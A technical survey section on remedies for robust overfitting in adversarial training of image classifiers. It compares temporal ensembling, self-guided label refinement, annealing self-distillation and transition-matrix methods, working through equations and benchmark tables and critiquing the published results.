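Switching teachers changed AutoAttack accuracy by about ten points. Accuracy varied less across methods, by 5.5 points with the first teacher and 4.1 with the second.

An entropy of 1.882 is high, equivalent to six or seven equally likely classes, whereas 0.059 is close to a hard label. People can still recognise most of the attacked images that fool even a very robust network, so labels this flat are probably less accurate than the hard labels for many of the unlearnable images. High entropy alone doesn't make a good teacher, since a teacher that was equally unsure about every image would teach nothing. The criterion is useful for comparing teachers that are already robust.

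It also helps explain why self-distillation works. A teacher with the student's architecture, taken at its peak, fails on many of the same images as the student, and its predictions for them probably have low confidence. If training continues past the peak, the teacher memorises those images and its predictions for them become confident. Hongsin Lee and Chung found that a teacher from the best checkpoint reduced the student's overfitting, while one from the last checkpoint made it worse.

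## Labels the model refines during its own training

A network can also generate its own soft labels during training, which avoids a separate run to train a teacher. However, its predictions are poor at the start and may reflect memorised details by the end, like those of a teacher taken from the last checkpoint. Self-labelling methods therefore average the network's predictions over time, limit their weight, or do both.

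### Temporal ensembling

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, who attribute robust overfitting to the memorisation of overconfident hard labels, tested whether the same images are difficult for different networks. They trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.85 (1 would mean the same order). Difficulty therefore depends mostly on the images rather than the training run, although this doesn't show that the labels are wrong.

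Many methods for mislabelled data discard the suspicious images, which is costly in adversarial training because it needs so much data. Temporal ensembling keeps every image. It comes from semi-supervised learning, where most images have no label. For each training image, the program stores a running average of the network's past predictions for the clean version and updates it once per epoch:

$$p_i\leftarrow 0.9\,p_i+0.1\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

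The loss on the attacked image x′ then gains a penalty:

$$-\log f_\theta(x_i')_y+w\,\|f_\theta(x_i')-\hat p_i\|_2^2$$

Here p̂ is the stored average, rescaled to sum to 1, and the weight w rises gradually to 30. Early in training, the network learns the easy images from their hard labels. Later, the penalty keeps it from becoming confident about the difficult images.

A weight of 30 is very strong. Suppose there are two classes and the stored average gives the labelled class a probability of 0.6. The hard label alone would push the prediction to 1, but the combined loss is lowest at 0.614. A soft label made of 97% stored average and 3% hard label would have the same effect. The average can still rise, but slowly. If the network minimised this loss in every epoch and made the same prediction for clean and attacked images, the average would take 100 epochs to rise from 0.6 to about 0.73.

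Because the stored average comes from clean images, the penalty also pulls the prediction for an attacked image towards the prediction for the clean one, much like the KL term in TRADES. Some of the benefit may come from this consistency rather than from softer labels. When Yinpeng Dong's team added temporal ensembling to TRADES on CIFAR-100, the best AutoAttack accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

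The table compares several remedies for robust overfitting by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Self-adaptive training uses a running average of the model's predictions as the label, and in co-teaching two networks choose training images for each other.

| Method | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Gap | Standard accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
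| Hard labels | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 | 84.82% |
| Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 | 85.16% |
| Co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.11 | 82.22% |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21% | 49.73% | 0.48 | 81.86% |
| Two teachers and weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% | 0.59 | 85.26% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 | 82.79% |

Temporal ensembling removes most of the overfitting but lowers standard accuracy by two points. Its lead over the alternatives is only 0.17 points at the best checkpoint, and two other methods are slightly ahead at the last, although Yinpeng Dong and colleagues conclude that it is more robust. The gain was larger on SVHN, where accuracy rose from 46.61% to 51.44% at the best checkpoint and from 38.24% to 50.61% at the last.

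### Self-guided label refinement

Daiwei Yu and colleagues, who had seen the loss gradient grow as overfitting set in, developed self-guided label refinement (SGLR), which puts the network's predictions directly into the label. They had noticed that adversarial training makes a network more confident in its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. After the learning rate drops, the network's confidence on attacked images exceeds its accuracy by a growing margin. Predictions from the middle of training are more trustworthy, so SGLR keeps some of their influence by averaging predictions over time.

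For each image, the method mixes the predictions for the clean and attacked versions, updates a running average, and blends the average with the hard label:

$$\tilde f=m\,f(x)+(1-m)\,f(x')$$

$$\tilde p_t=\alpha\,\tilde p_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde f$$

$$q=r\,\tilde p_t+(1-r)\,y_{\text{hard}}$$

The mixing weight r is the share of the label that comes from the network. Here, m is the share of the clean prediction, written as λ in the original paper.

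Take a picture of a cat, with the classes cat, dog and truck, and let m = 0.5 and α = 0.9. The network predicts (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) for the clean picture, but the attack changes this to (0.24, 0.66, 0.10). The mixture is (0.42, 0.48, 0.10), which slightly favours "dog". If the running average was (0.62, 0.28, 0.10), it moves only to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With r = 0.2, the new label is

$$0.2\times(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)+0.8\times(1,\,0,\,0)=(0.92,\,0.06,\,0.02)$$

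Uniform smoothing with the same r would give (0.867, 0.067, 0.067). The SGLR label ranks "dog" above "truck" and takes less probability away from "cat". If SGLR works better than uniform smoothing, the reason can't simply be that its labels are softer.

The gradient shows where the method makes a difference. With p for the current prediction on the attacked image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw outputs is

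$$p-q=(1-r)(p-y_{\text{hard}})+r\,(p-\tilde p_t)$$

If the running average equalled the current prediction, the last part would vanish, and SGLR would be ordinary training on hard labels with a gradient one fifth smaller. SGLR restrains the network only when the two differ, for example when the network's confidence about an image jumps after the learning rate drops. Uniform smoothing at r = 0.2 fixes the target for the labelled class at 0.82 on CIFAR-10, whereas the SGLR target rises with the network's confidence. SGLR therefore slows memorisation but wouldn't stop it if training went on indefinitely.

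Reimplementations of SGLR should follow these formulas rather than the printed algorithm, which takes the loss on the clean image and uses only the running average as the label, without the hard label.

### The theory behind SGLR

Daiwei Yu's team argued that overfitting networks store information about particular labels in their weights. Their Theorem 1 states that if the original label distribution is mixed with a uniform one, in proportions λ and 1 − λ, then for some λ the weights hold no more label information than before, up to a constant.

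This is trivially true because every image has the same uniform label at λ = 0, which leaves no label information to store. The theorem doesn't identify a useful λ, and it concerns uniform smoothing, not labels built from predictions. The team expects better-informed labels to do more, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Labels that a network computes also depend on its weights, so the information shared by the labels and weights could even increase. The proof also has a gap, because it treats the entropy of a mixed distribution as the average of the two entropies, when mixing two different distributions always gives a higher entropy than that.

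Proposition 1 links SGLR to symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for noisy labels. Write H(a, b) for −Σ aₖ log bₖ and H(p) for the entropy of the prediction. If the label is (1 − r)y + rp, the two losses are

$$\ell_{\text{SGLR}}=(1-r)H(y,p)+r\,H(p)$$

$$\ell_{\text{SCE}}=(1-r)H(y,p)+r\,H(p,y)$$

Since H(p, y) = H(p) + KL(p‖y), it follows that

$$\ell_{\text{SGLR}}=\ell_{\text{SCE}}-r\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,y)$$

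The minus sign in the proposition is correct, and the plus sign in the last line of the published proof is an error. With a hard label, the KL term contains log 0, so the equation needs a finite number in place of log 0.

The algebra is sound, but it doesn't explain why SGLR reduces overconfidence. Minimising H(p) makes a network more confident. If the training program treats the label as a constant, as is usual, only the slightly weaker hard-label gradient remains. For simplicity, Daiwei Yu and colleagues left the running average and the attacked images out of this derivation, and those parts could limit the network's confidence.

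Theorem 2 is about noise tolerance. Unlike NRAT's losses, SGLR's loss is not symmetric, meaning that its values for all possible labels don't add up to a constant. In the proof, the team derives a remainder that depends on the classifier's entropy, assumes that this is small, and drops it, which is why they call the method "nearly noise-tolerant". That description is generous, because at r = 0.2 four fifths of the label is still the hard label, and the sum of the cross-entropies for all possible hard labels varies widely. Over ten classes, it is 23.0 when the prediction is uniform, but 41.5 when one class has a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. For noise that favours particular classes, the theorem has the same zero-loss condition as NRAT's guarantee.

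### How well SGLR works

Daiwei Yu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with a perturbation radius of 8/255, using a ResNet-18 except in the row marked as a larger network. All figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and method | Hard labels, best | Hard labels, last | SGLR, best | SGLR, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 47.7% | 40.2% | 51.2% | 50.2% |
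| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 49.0% | 46.8% | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, plain, larger network | 51.2% | 45.6% | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training | 22.7% | 18.1% | 27.5% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.6% | 23.4% | 27.1% | 26.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 7.5 points to 1.0, and standard accuracy at the last checkpoint rose from 82.4% to 83.0%. Unlike temporal ensembling, SGLR didn't trade standard accuracy for robustness here. The large gain on CIFAR-100 is partly due to a weak baseline. Other teams measured nearly 25% for the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training with the same architecture. Against that figure, the gain would be about 2.6 points instead of 4.8.

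SGLR also beat temporal ensembling, which Daiwei Yu's team lists at 50.6% for the best checkpoint and 49.6% for the last. The team probably took these numbers from Yinpeng Dong's earlier paper and did not rerun the method, because both figures match that paper's. The PGD figures match too, although the original attack had ten steps and the new table lists 20. The team's row for distillation from a separate teacher also seems to combine two sets of results, with standard accuracies that match Chengyu Dong's fixed settings and AutoAttack accuracies that match his automatic ones. For the method with two teachers and weight averaging, Yu's team reports 49.3% at the best checkpoint, where Yinpeng Dong's team had measured 50.4%. Because results differ this much between laboratories, SGLR's lead of 0.6 points over temporal ensembling means little.

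PGD overestimates the benefit of SGLR, as it does with uniform smoothing. The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 5.7 points under PGD-20 and 3.5 under AutoAttack. To rule out gradient masking, the team also attacked the networks with images made to fool a ResNet-34. At the last checkpoint, SGLR did better than hard labels on images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack (72.9% vs. 70.1%) but slightly worse on those made with PGD (64.1% vs. 64.9%).

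*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024) reports that a later method is more accurate than SGLR at every radius under FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks. All three attacks rely on gradients, so a comparison under AutoAttack would be more convincing.

### Wrong labels and overconfidence

Daiwei Yu and colleagues also tested SGLR after randomly redrawing the labels of 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images. This makes about 36% of the labels wrong, since a tenth of the draws return the correct class. With hard labels, training accuracy approached 100% and ended more than 50 points above test accuracy. With SGLR, training accuracy stayed below the share of untouched labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was almost zero, and test accuracy kept rising.

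This is good evidence that SGLR keeps a network from memorising fixed wrong labels. A table for other noise rates shows smaller benefits. At 20% noise, the values are 37.8 for hard labels, 35.5 for uniform smoothing and 33.8 for SGLR. At 80%, they are 81.6, 80.4 and 78.9 respectively. The table doesn't name the quantity, but lower appears to be better.

The team measured overconfidence by the expected calibration error, which is roughly the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

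| Attack | Hard labels, best | Hard labels, last | SGLR, best | SGLR, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Square Attack | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

SGLR prevents the late rise under both attacks, but under Square Attack its best checkpoint is worse calibrated than the one trained on hard labels. Daiwei Yu and colleagues concede that the network is still not well calibrated. They also caution that they measured calibration over the whole dataset rather than image by image, which may give a false sense of how reliable the confidence is. Errors could cancel out if the labels are too sharp for some images and too flat for others.

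### Varying the mixing weight and temperature

A temperature T can also rescale the predictions before they enter the label. Daiwei Yu's team tried several combinations of r and T on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists standard accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Temperature | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4 / 43.7 | 83.5 / 54.9 | 82.8 / 54.2 | 78.5 / 52.7 | 69.1 / 48.3 |
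| 1.5 | 83.2 / 45.7 | 82.9 / 55.9 | 83.1 / 53.2 | 80.6 / 50.4 | 74.5 / 49.8 |
| 2 | 82.9 / 45.8 | 84.4 / 53.9 | 83.9 / 52.0 | 78.5 / 50.9 | 75.6 / 47.8 |

At r = 0 the label contains no prediction, so the temperature shouldn't matter, yet robust accuracy in that column varies by 2.1 points. If this is ordinary variation between runs, the table doesn't show whether r = 0.2 or r = 0.4 is better at a temperature of 1, or clearly rank the temperatures. The jump from r = 0 to r = 0.2 and the loss of standard accuracy at r = 0.8 are much too large to be chance.

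### Annealing self-distillation rectification

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, average the network's weights instead of its predictions. Their method, ADR, came from comparing a robust ResNet-18 with an ordinary one, both trained on CIFAR-10. When they tested the networks on CIFAR-100 images, most of which belong to classes absent from CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was confident and the robust one was uncertain. The robust network was also less confident about images it misclassified, and its predictions changed much less under attack.

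From this last observation, Wu and colleagues conclude that an image and all its permitted perturbations should share one soft label. Chengyu Dong's team held that the label should change with the perturbation, because the true label distribution does. ADR can soften the label in general, but because it uses the same label for every perturbation, it can't correct the mismatch that a particular attack creates between the label and the true distribution.

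The teacher in ADR is a copy of the network whose weights θ_t follow the trained weights θ_s:

$$\theta_t\leftarrow 0.995\,\theta_t+0.005\,\theta_s$$

The copy classifies the clean image, and a temperature flattens its prediction. On CIFAR-10 the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 during training, because the copy is inaccurate early on and its predictions should then be treated as little more than uniform noise. The mixing weight λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 as the copy improves, and both values follow a cosine curve. The resulting label replaces the hard label in both the attack and the training loss.

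If the copy misclassifies an image, ADR lowers the mixing weight for that image. With P for the flattened prediction, y for the labelled class and ψ for the class the copy prefers,

$$\lambda_i=\lambda-(P_\psi-P_y)$$

and the result can't go below zero. Suppose λ = 0.7 and the copy predicts (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) for a cat. The difference is 0.2, so λᵢ falls to 0.5 and the label becomes (0.65, 0.25, 0.10). This rule always keeps the labelled class on top. If d is the difference P_ψ − P_y, the labelled class leads by

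$$(1-\lambda)(1+d)+d^2$$

which is positive whenever λ is below 1. (If λᵢ reaches zero, the label is simply the hard one.)

The averaged weights reflect roughly the last 200 updates, or about half an epoch on CIFAR-10, so the copy is never far behind the network. Much of the restraint must therefore come from the temperature and the mixing weight. A temperature above 1 flattens the prediction, the network learns the flatter label, and the next label is flatter still. At a temperature of 2 and λ = 0.95, a ten-class network that matched its label exactly would eventually give the labelled class a probability of only 0.18, if the other nine classes were equally likely. Training stops long before that, but the calculation shows how far these settings can flatten the labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings vary between datasets and that poor ones limit the gains.

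They tested ADR with a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and method | Hard labels, best | Hard labels, last | ADR, best | ADR, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 48.81% | 43.19% | 50.38% | 47.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10% | 48.17% | 51.02% | 50.40% |
| CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training | 24.95% | 19.66% | 26.87% | 24.23% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.71% | 23.78% | 26.42% | 25.15% |
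| Tiny-ImageNet, plain adversarial training | 18.06% | 15.86% | 19.46% | 18.83% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, TRADES | 17.35% | 16.40% | 19.17% | 18.86% |

ADR raises accuracy in every row but doesn't eliminate overfitting. In plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it leaves a gap of 3.2 points, compared with about one point for temporal ensembling and SGLR. This may be because its teacher follows the network so closely that it soon picks up whatever the network memorises. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, the gap grew from 0.9 points to 1.3.

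The evidence for a real gain is nevertheless better for ADR than for SGLR, because Wu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment five times. Under a 100-step PGD attack, robust accuracy averaged 54.91% with ADR and 52.60% without it, with standard deviations below 0.2 points. Average standard accuracy differed by at most 0.02 points. On a wide residual network, ADR raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.12% to 53.25% and lowered standard accuracy by half a point, although they hadn't adjusted the settings for that network.

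ADR also adds little training time. It needs one extra forward pass per training step, which lengthened an epoch on CIFAR-10 from 81 to 83 seconds for a ResNet-18 and from 575 to 610 seconds for a WRN-34-10.

The team argues that ADR outperforms distillation from a separate teacher, reporting 28.50% on CIFAR-100 compared with 26.70% for the best distillation method in its table. But the 28.50% result comes from a version of ADR that also averages the weights at test time and perturbs them during training. ADR alone reached 26.87%, practically the same as the best distillation method.

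### Why the best mixing weights differ

SGLR worked best with a mixing weight r of about 0.2, whereas the automatic search chose 0.8 for a separate teacher on CIFAR-10. The likely explanation is that a separate teacher has already finished training, so it classifies most training images correctly from the student's first step, while a network that labels its own images starts with almost random predictions. At r = 0.8, the self-labelling network can reinforce its own mistakes, because a wrong class can get more weight than the labelled one, which is impossible at r = 0.2.

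When the running average is close to the current prediction, a mixing weight of 0.8 leaves only about a fifth of the gradient that the hard label would give. The network then learns slowly even from images it could classify, which would explain why standard accuracy fell to 69.1%. A fixed teacher avoids this problem because its confident, correct predictions keep moving an untrained student in the right direction.

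But a network that labels its own images doesn't necessarily need a small weight. ADR uses weights of 0.7 to 0.95 with a teacher made from the same network, and the penalty in temporal ensembling acts like a weight of about 0.97 in the two-class example. ADR reduces the weight for every image its teacher gets wrong, which matters most early in training, and temporal ensembling starts with a small penalty. SGLR uses the same r throughout training, so r has to be safe when the predictions are still bad.

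Wu and colleagues also started ADR from a network that had already been through adversarial training, so that its teacher was competent from the first step. Robust accuracy was 50.11%, compared with 50.38% from a random start, so a poor initial teacher does no lasting harm when ADR's safeguards are in place. They found that robust accuracy was highest with a moderately large mixing weight and a suitable temperature, while standard accuracy was better with a smaller weight. Changing both settings during training improved robustness. Running SGLR with a mixing weight that rises over time would test whether its best weight is so low because the weight is fixed.

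### Does it matter which wrong class gets the probability?

SGLR and ADR both assume that a label should show which wrong classes an image resembles. Difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS) provides a useful comparison. It also draws on the network's own record, but only to decide how much to soften each label, and it treats all wrong classes alike. Hyungyu Lee and colleagues (2026) compared it with older methods by training a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs:

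| Labels | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| Temporal ensembling | 85.83% | 58.31% | 52.84% |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.94% | 57.52% | 52.94% |
| Two teachers and weight averaging | 88.28% | 57.93% | 53.49% |
| DPLS | 86.17% | 58.14% | 53.98% |

This rerun confirms that temporal ensembling improves robustness and lowers standard accuracy, but the robustness gain is only one point under A³, compared with 2.9 points under AutoAttack in the original ResNet-18 experiments. Temporal ensembling has the highest accuracy under PGD, but DPLS is more than a point ahead of it under A³, the stronger attack.

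On this evidence, a soft label can be useful even if it doesn't indicate which wrong class is most plausible. Choosing the right images to give soft labels may matter more. DPLS may also do better because it fixes its labels at epoch 90, shortly before the learning rate drops, so they can't become more confident as the network memorises the training data. The comparison doesn't include SGLR or ADR, whose labels carry more detail about the wrong classes.

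DPLS's results also depend on how it measures difficulty. In plain adversarial training, counting the network's own misclassifications gave 54.03% under A³, while using its average cross-entropy loss gave 52.73%. A difficulty score from other networks, trained without attacks, gave 52.9%. The choice of measure therefore matters at least as much as whether the score comes from the network itself.

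Wei, Guo and Wang would expect it to matter how a label divides probability among the wrong classes, since in their account soft labels help by preserving features that classes share. For a picture of a car, a label that gives "truck" some probability should preserve wheels as a feature better than one that spreads the same amount over "frog" and "deer". They expect temporal ensembling to preserve shared features, as a separate teacher's labels do. Shuffling the wrong-class probabilities within each SGLR or ADR label would directly test whether the division matters, since the labels would be just as soft but would no longer show which classes look alike.

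## Transition-matrix models of adversarial labels

Transition-matrix models keep the hard label and correct the network's prediction, whereas smoothing, teacher labels and self-labelling change the label that the network trains on. The transition matrix comes from research on mislabelled datasets and is a table of probabilities that one label corresponds to another.

### Transition matrices for mislabelled data

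Most of the first methods for noisy labels tried to estimate such a matrix, as Cordeiro and Carneiro recount in *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020). The entry T_ij is the probability that an image of true class i carries the label j. Suppose annotators write "dog" for 20% of cats and "cat" for 10% of dogs, and get every truck right. With the classes in the order cat, dog, truck, the matrix is

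$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2&0\\0.1&0.9&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If p gives the probability of each true class for an image, the recorded label has the distribution

$$\tilde p_j=\sum_i p_i\,T_{ij}$$

A picture that shows a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1 is therefore labeled "cat" with probability 0.73 and "dog" with probability 0.27.

*Dirichlet-Based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* (Bae, Shin and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to train with a known transition matrix T. Forward correction multiplies the network's prediction by T and compares the result with the recorded label. If a cat is labelled "dog", a network that is certain of "cat" has a loss of −log 0.2, or 1.61, where the ordinary loss would be infinite. With a correct matrix and unlimited data, the network with the lowest loss predicts the true distribution. But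 the network can still reduce its loss on that single picture to 0.11 by predicting "dog", so forward correction does not remove the incentive to memorise. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) uses the same forward step and then blends the trained network's predictions with the recorded labels.

Backward correction uses the inverse of T to combine the losses for different labels. In the example, the loss for a picture labelled "cat" becomes 1.29 times the usual loss for "cat" minus 0.29 times the loss for "dog". Averaged over the annotators' errors, this equals the loss on the true label. But a network can make the subtracted part arbitrarily large by driving the probability of "dog" towards zero, which may be why backward correction can make training unstable.

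Reweighting gives each image a weight equal to the probability that its label is the true one divided by the probability of seeing that label. The ambiguous picture above would get a weight of 0.37 if labelled "dog" (0.1/0.27) and 1.23 if labelled "cat" (0.9/0.73). These weights depend on the network's estimate of the true class, which is what training is supposed to produce. Bae and colleagues instead sample images with probability proportional to their weights, and this beat the other uses of the matrix on several benchmarks.

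All of this assumes that T is known. Researchers have estimated it from a pretrained network or a small set of clean labels, but Cordeiro and Carneiro list the difficulty of estimating T as the main drawback of the approach. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) shows that researchers are still working on the problem.

Using a single matrix for the whole dataset also assumes that every cat is equally likely to be mistaken for a dog. *Noisy Ostracods* (2024), which introduces a real-world dataset of small crustaceans, reports poor results even with a matrix computed from manually checked labels, and suggests that this assumption is the reason. A matrix that depends on the image, T(x), avoids the assumption but is harder to estimate, since each image usually has only one recorded label. *Improving the Instance-Dependent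 Transition Matrix Estimation by Exploiting Self-Supervised Learning* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is one attempt to improve this estimate.

### Mapping the attack's label back to the original

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, applied the idea to attacks. Their method, MAN, maps the adversarial label (the wrong class that an attack induces) to the natural label (the class of the original image). The attacker chooses the adversarial label in advance in a targeted attack, while the search determines it in an untargeted one.

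Some earlier defences tried to remove the perturbation from the image. On CIFAR-10, that means restoring 3,072 colour values, and any remaining perturbation can still mislead the classifier. By comparison, a transition matrix for ten classes has only 100 entries.

MAN's matrix depends on the image and maps the misleading label to the right one, the reverse of the usual direction. Multiplying a prediction by this matrix corrects it directly, so the matrix doesn't need to be inverted. It is also easier to estimate than a matrix for mislabelled data, because the training program generates the attacks and has access to both labels.

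For n clean images, the program creates n attacked versions and trains on all 2n. Each image x has a natural label y and a starting label a. On a clean image, a is simply y. On an attacked image, a is the adversarial label. The matrix is

$$T_{ij}(x)=P(y=j\mid a=i,\;x)$$

A second neural network, the transition network, looks at the image and outputs this matrix. The ordinary classifier, which Zhou and colleagues call the target network, outputs a prediction h(x). The final answer is the product of the two:

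$$\hat y_j=\sum_i h_i(x)\,T_{ij}(x)$$

Take an attacked picture of a cat, again with the classes cat, dog and truck. The target network predicts (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), so the attack has made it answer "dog". The transition network outputs

$$T(x)=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.05&0.05\\0.8&0.15&0.05\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row means that if the classifier labels this picture "dog", it is really a cat with probability 0.8. The final probability of "cat" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.75. The other two classes get 0.125 each, so the predicted class changes from "dog" to "cat".

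The two networks have separate losses. With ω for the parameters of the transition network and θ for those of the target network, they are

$$L_T(\omega)=-\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n}\log T_{a_i y_i}(x_i;\omega)$$

$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta)=-\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n}\log\sum_k h_k(x_i;\theta)\,T_{k y_i}(x_i;\omega)$$

The first loss uses the known starting label to select one row of the matrix, and is lower when that row gives the natural label a higher probability. In the example it is −log 0.8, or 0.22. The second loss uses the target network's actual prediction and scores the final answer, giving −log 0.75, or 0.29. Without the matrix, the target network's loss on this picture would be 1.61.

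Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier and the transition network together. For each batch, they perturbed the images with a ten-step PGD attack, ran the clean and perturbed images through both networks, and updated both sets of parameters. They also tried training only the transition network, with a fixed classifier trained without adversarial examples, and found this less robust.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

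Zhou and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for each network and a perturbation radius of 8/255. In the main tests, the attacker has full access to both networks and targets the final output. MART is a variant of adversarial training that emphasizes misclassified images. Each cell gives the accuracy without MAN, then with it.

| Dataset and training method | Standard accuracy | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
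|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 83.39% → 82.72% | 42.38% → 44.83% | 39.01% → 39.43% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 80.70% → 80.34% | 46.29% → 48.65% | 42.71% → 44.40% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 78.21% → 77.83% | 50.23% → 50.95% | 43.96% → 44.42% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, plain | 48.40% → 48.29% | 17.35% → 18.15% | 11.27% → 12.45% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, TRADES | 48.25% → 48.19% | 19.17% → 20.12% | 12.63% → 12.86% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MART | 47.83% → 47.79% | 20.90% → 21.22% | 15.57% → 15.84% |

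MAN's reported CIFAR-10 gains over plain adversarial training, 5.78% against PGD and 1.08% against AutoAttack, are relative. The absolute gains are 2.45 and 0.42 percentage points. The AutoAttack gain is smaller than the standard deviation of either result (0.51 points for plain training and 0.73 for MAN), so it could be due to chance. The 1.69-point gain with TRADES is about three standard deviations and more likely to be real.

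Batch size had a much larger effect than the matrix. The main experiments use batches of 1,024 images to save time. With batches of 128, plain adversarial training reached 43.55% accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.5 points more than with batches of 1,024 and well above MAN with the larger batches. MAN still raised accuracy at the smaller size, to 44.67%.

MAN needs two networks, so Zhou and colleagues checked whether the extra parameters explain its advantage. They adversarially trained a pair of ResNet-18s and averaged their outputs. The pair scored 42.40% under PGD and 39.09% under AutoAttack, hardly better than one network. Extra parameters therefore don't account for the PGD gain, but under AutoAttack MAN beat the pair by only a third of a percentage point.

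MAN improved robustness most when both networks used VGG-19, an older architecture, raising AutoAttack accuracy from 26.00% to 33.19%. The baseline was weak, however, and VGG-19 with MAN was still less robust than ResNet-18 without it.

### A large gain that does not carry over

Three other attacks gave far more striking results on CIFAR-10. FWA shifts brightness between neighbouring pixels. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) and DDN both search for a change with small Euclidean (ℓ2) length, with a stated limit of 0.5.

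| Attack | Plain | Plain with MAN | TRADES | TRADES with MAN | MART | MART with MAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWA | 15.44% | 29.53% | 20.54% | 29.13% | 25.56% | 31.23% |
| CW | 0.00% | 43.17% | 0.00% | 1.46% | 0.02% | 1.53% |
| DDN | 0.09% | 10.63% | 0.06% | 0.31% | 0.07% | 0.47% |

The gain against FWA persists across training methods, but the gain against CW falls from 43 points to about 1.5 with TRADES and MART. On Tiny-ImageNet, too, MAN raised accuracy against CW from zero to 16.27% in plain training but to less than 1% with TRADES and MART. If modelling the attack's label flips gave real protection against ℓ2 attacks, the benefit should not depend so heavily on the training method. Zhou and colleagues note the problem and leave it for later work.

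The DDN row shows that the CW figure overstates the network's robustness. If both attacks keep to the same limit, a network that withstands DDN on only 10.63% of images can't be robust on 43.17%, so CW must have missed adversarial examples on at least 32% of the test set.

The zeros in the baseline columns are also suspicious. CW searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and unless the program enforces a limit, that perturbation can be as large as necessary. Without a limit, any network should score close to zero, and a score of 43% would mean that the attack had failed.

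Zhou and colleagues ran five standard checks for gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients an attacker needs without making the model more robust. MAN passed all five. For example, one-step PGD was weaker than 40-step PGD, and attacks made on another network were weaker than attacks made on MAN itself. But the checks used PGD, AutoAttack and random sampling under the ℓ∞ limit, so they don't explain the odd results under CW.

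### Attacks designed for the transition matrix

A defence with an extra component needs to be tested against attacks that account for it. Besides attacking the final output, Zhou and colleagues tried to corrupt the transition matrix directly. They chose a false matrix that reverses the order of the classes, swapping the first with the last and so on, and used PGD to push the transition network's output towards it. Accuracy fell only to 70.18%, so this attack was much weaker than PGD on the final output.

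Their "dual" attack adds the target network's own loss to the loss on the final answer, to fool both at once:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathrm{CE}\big(h(x')\,T(x'),\,y\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(h(x'),\,y\big)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy. The table compares it with the attack on the final output alone, for the same network.

| Attack aims at | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack | FWA | CW | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
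| Final output | 44.83% | 39.43% | 29.53% | 43.17% | 10.63% |
| Final output and target network | 70.63% | 45.13% | 64.09% | 45.21% | 38.16% |

The dual attack is weaker in every column, by almost 26 points under PGD. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it mainly follows the gradient of the target network, and that the matrix then corrects the resulting error. An attacker has no reason to use the dual attack, since dropping the second term makes it stronger. MAN's measured robustness can't be higher than its lowest score under a given limit, so the dual results don't raise it.

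The second term can have little effect anyway, because much of the attack is aimed at fooling a target network that is already wrong on most images. In the jointly trained system, that network on its own classifies just 8.67% of the clean test images correctly, slightly below chance.

### Correcting labels or classifying images

The target network's 8.67% accuracy on clean images also raises doubts about what the matrix does. The theory assumes that this network predicts starting labels, which are the same as natural labels on clean images, so it should get most of those images right. The complete system gets 82.72% of them right, so the matrix must have corrected the network's answer on at least 74% of clean images, even though there was no attack to undo.

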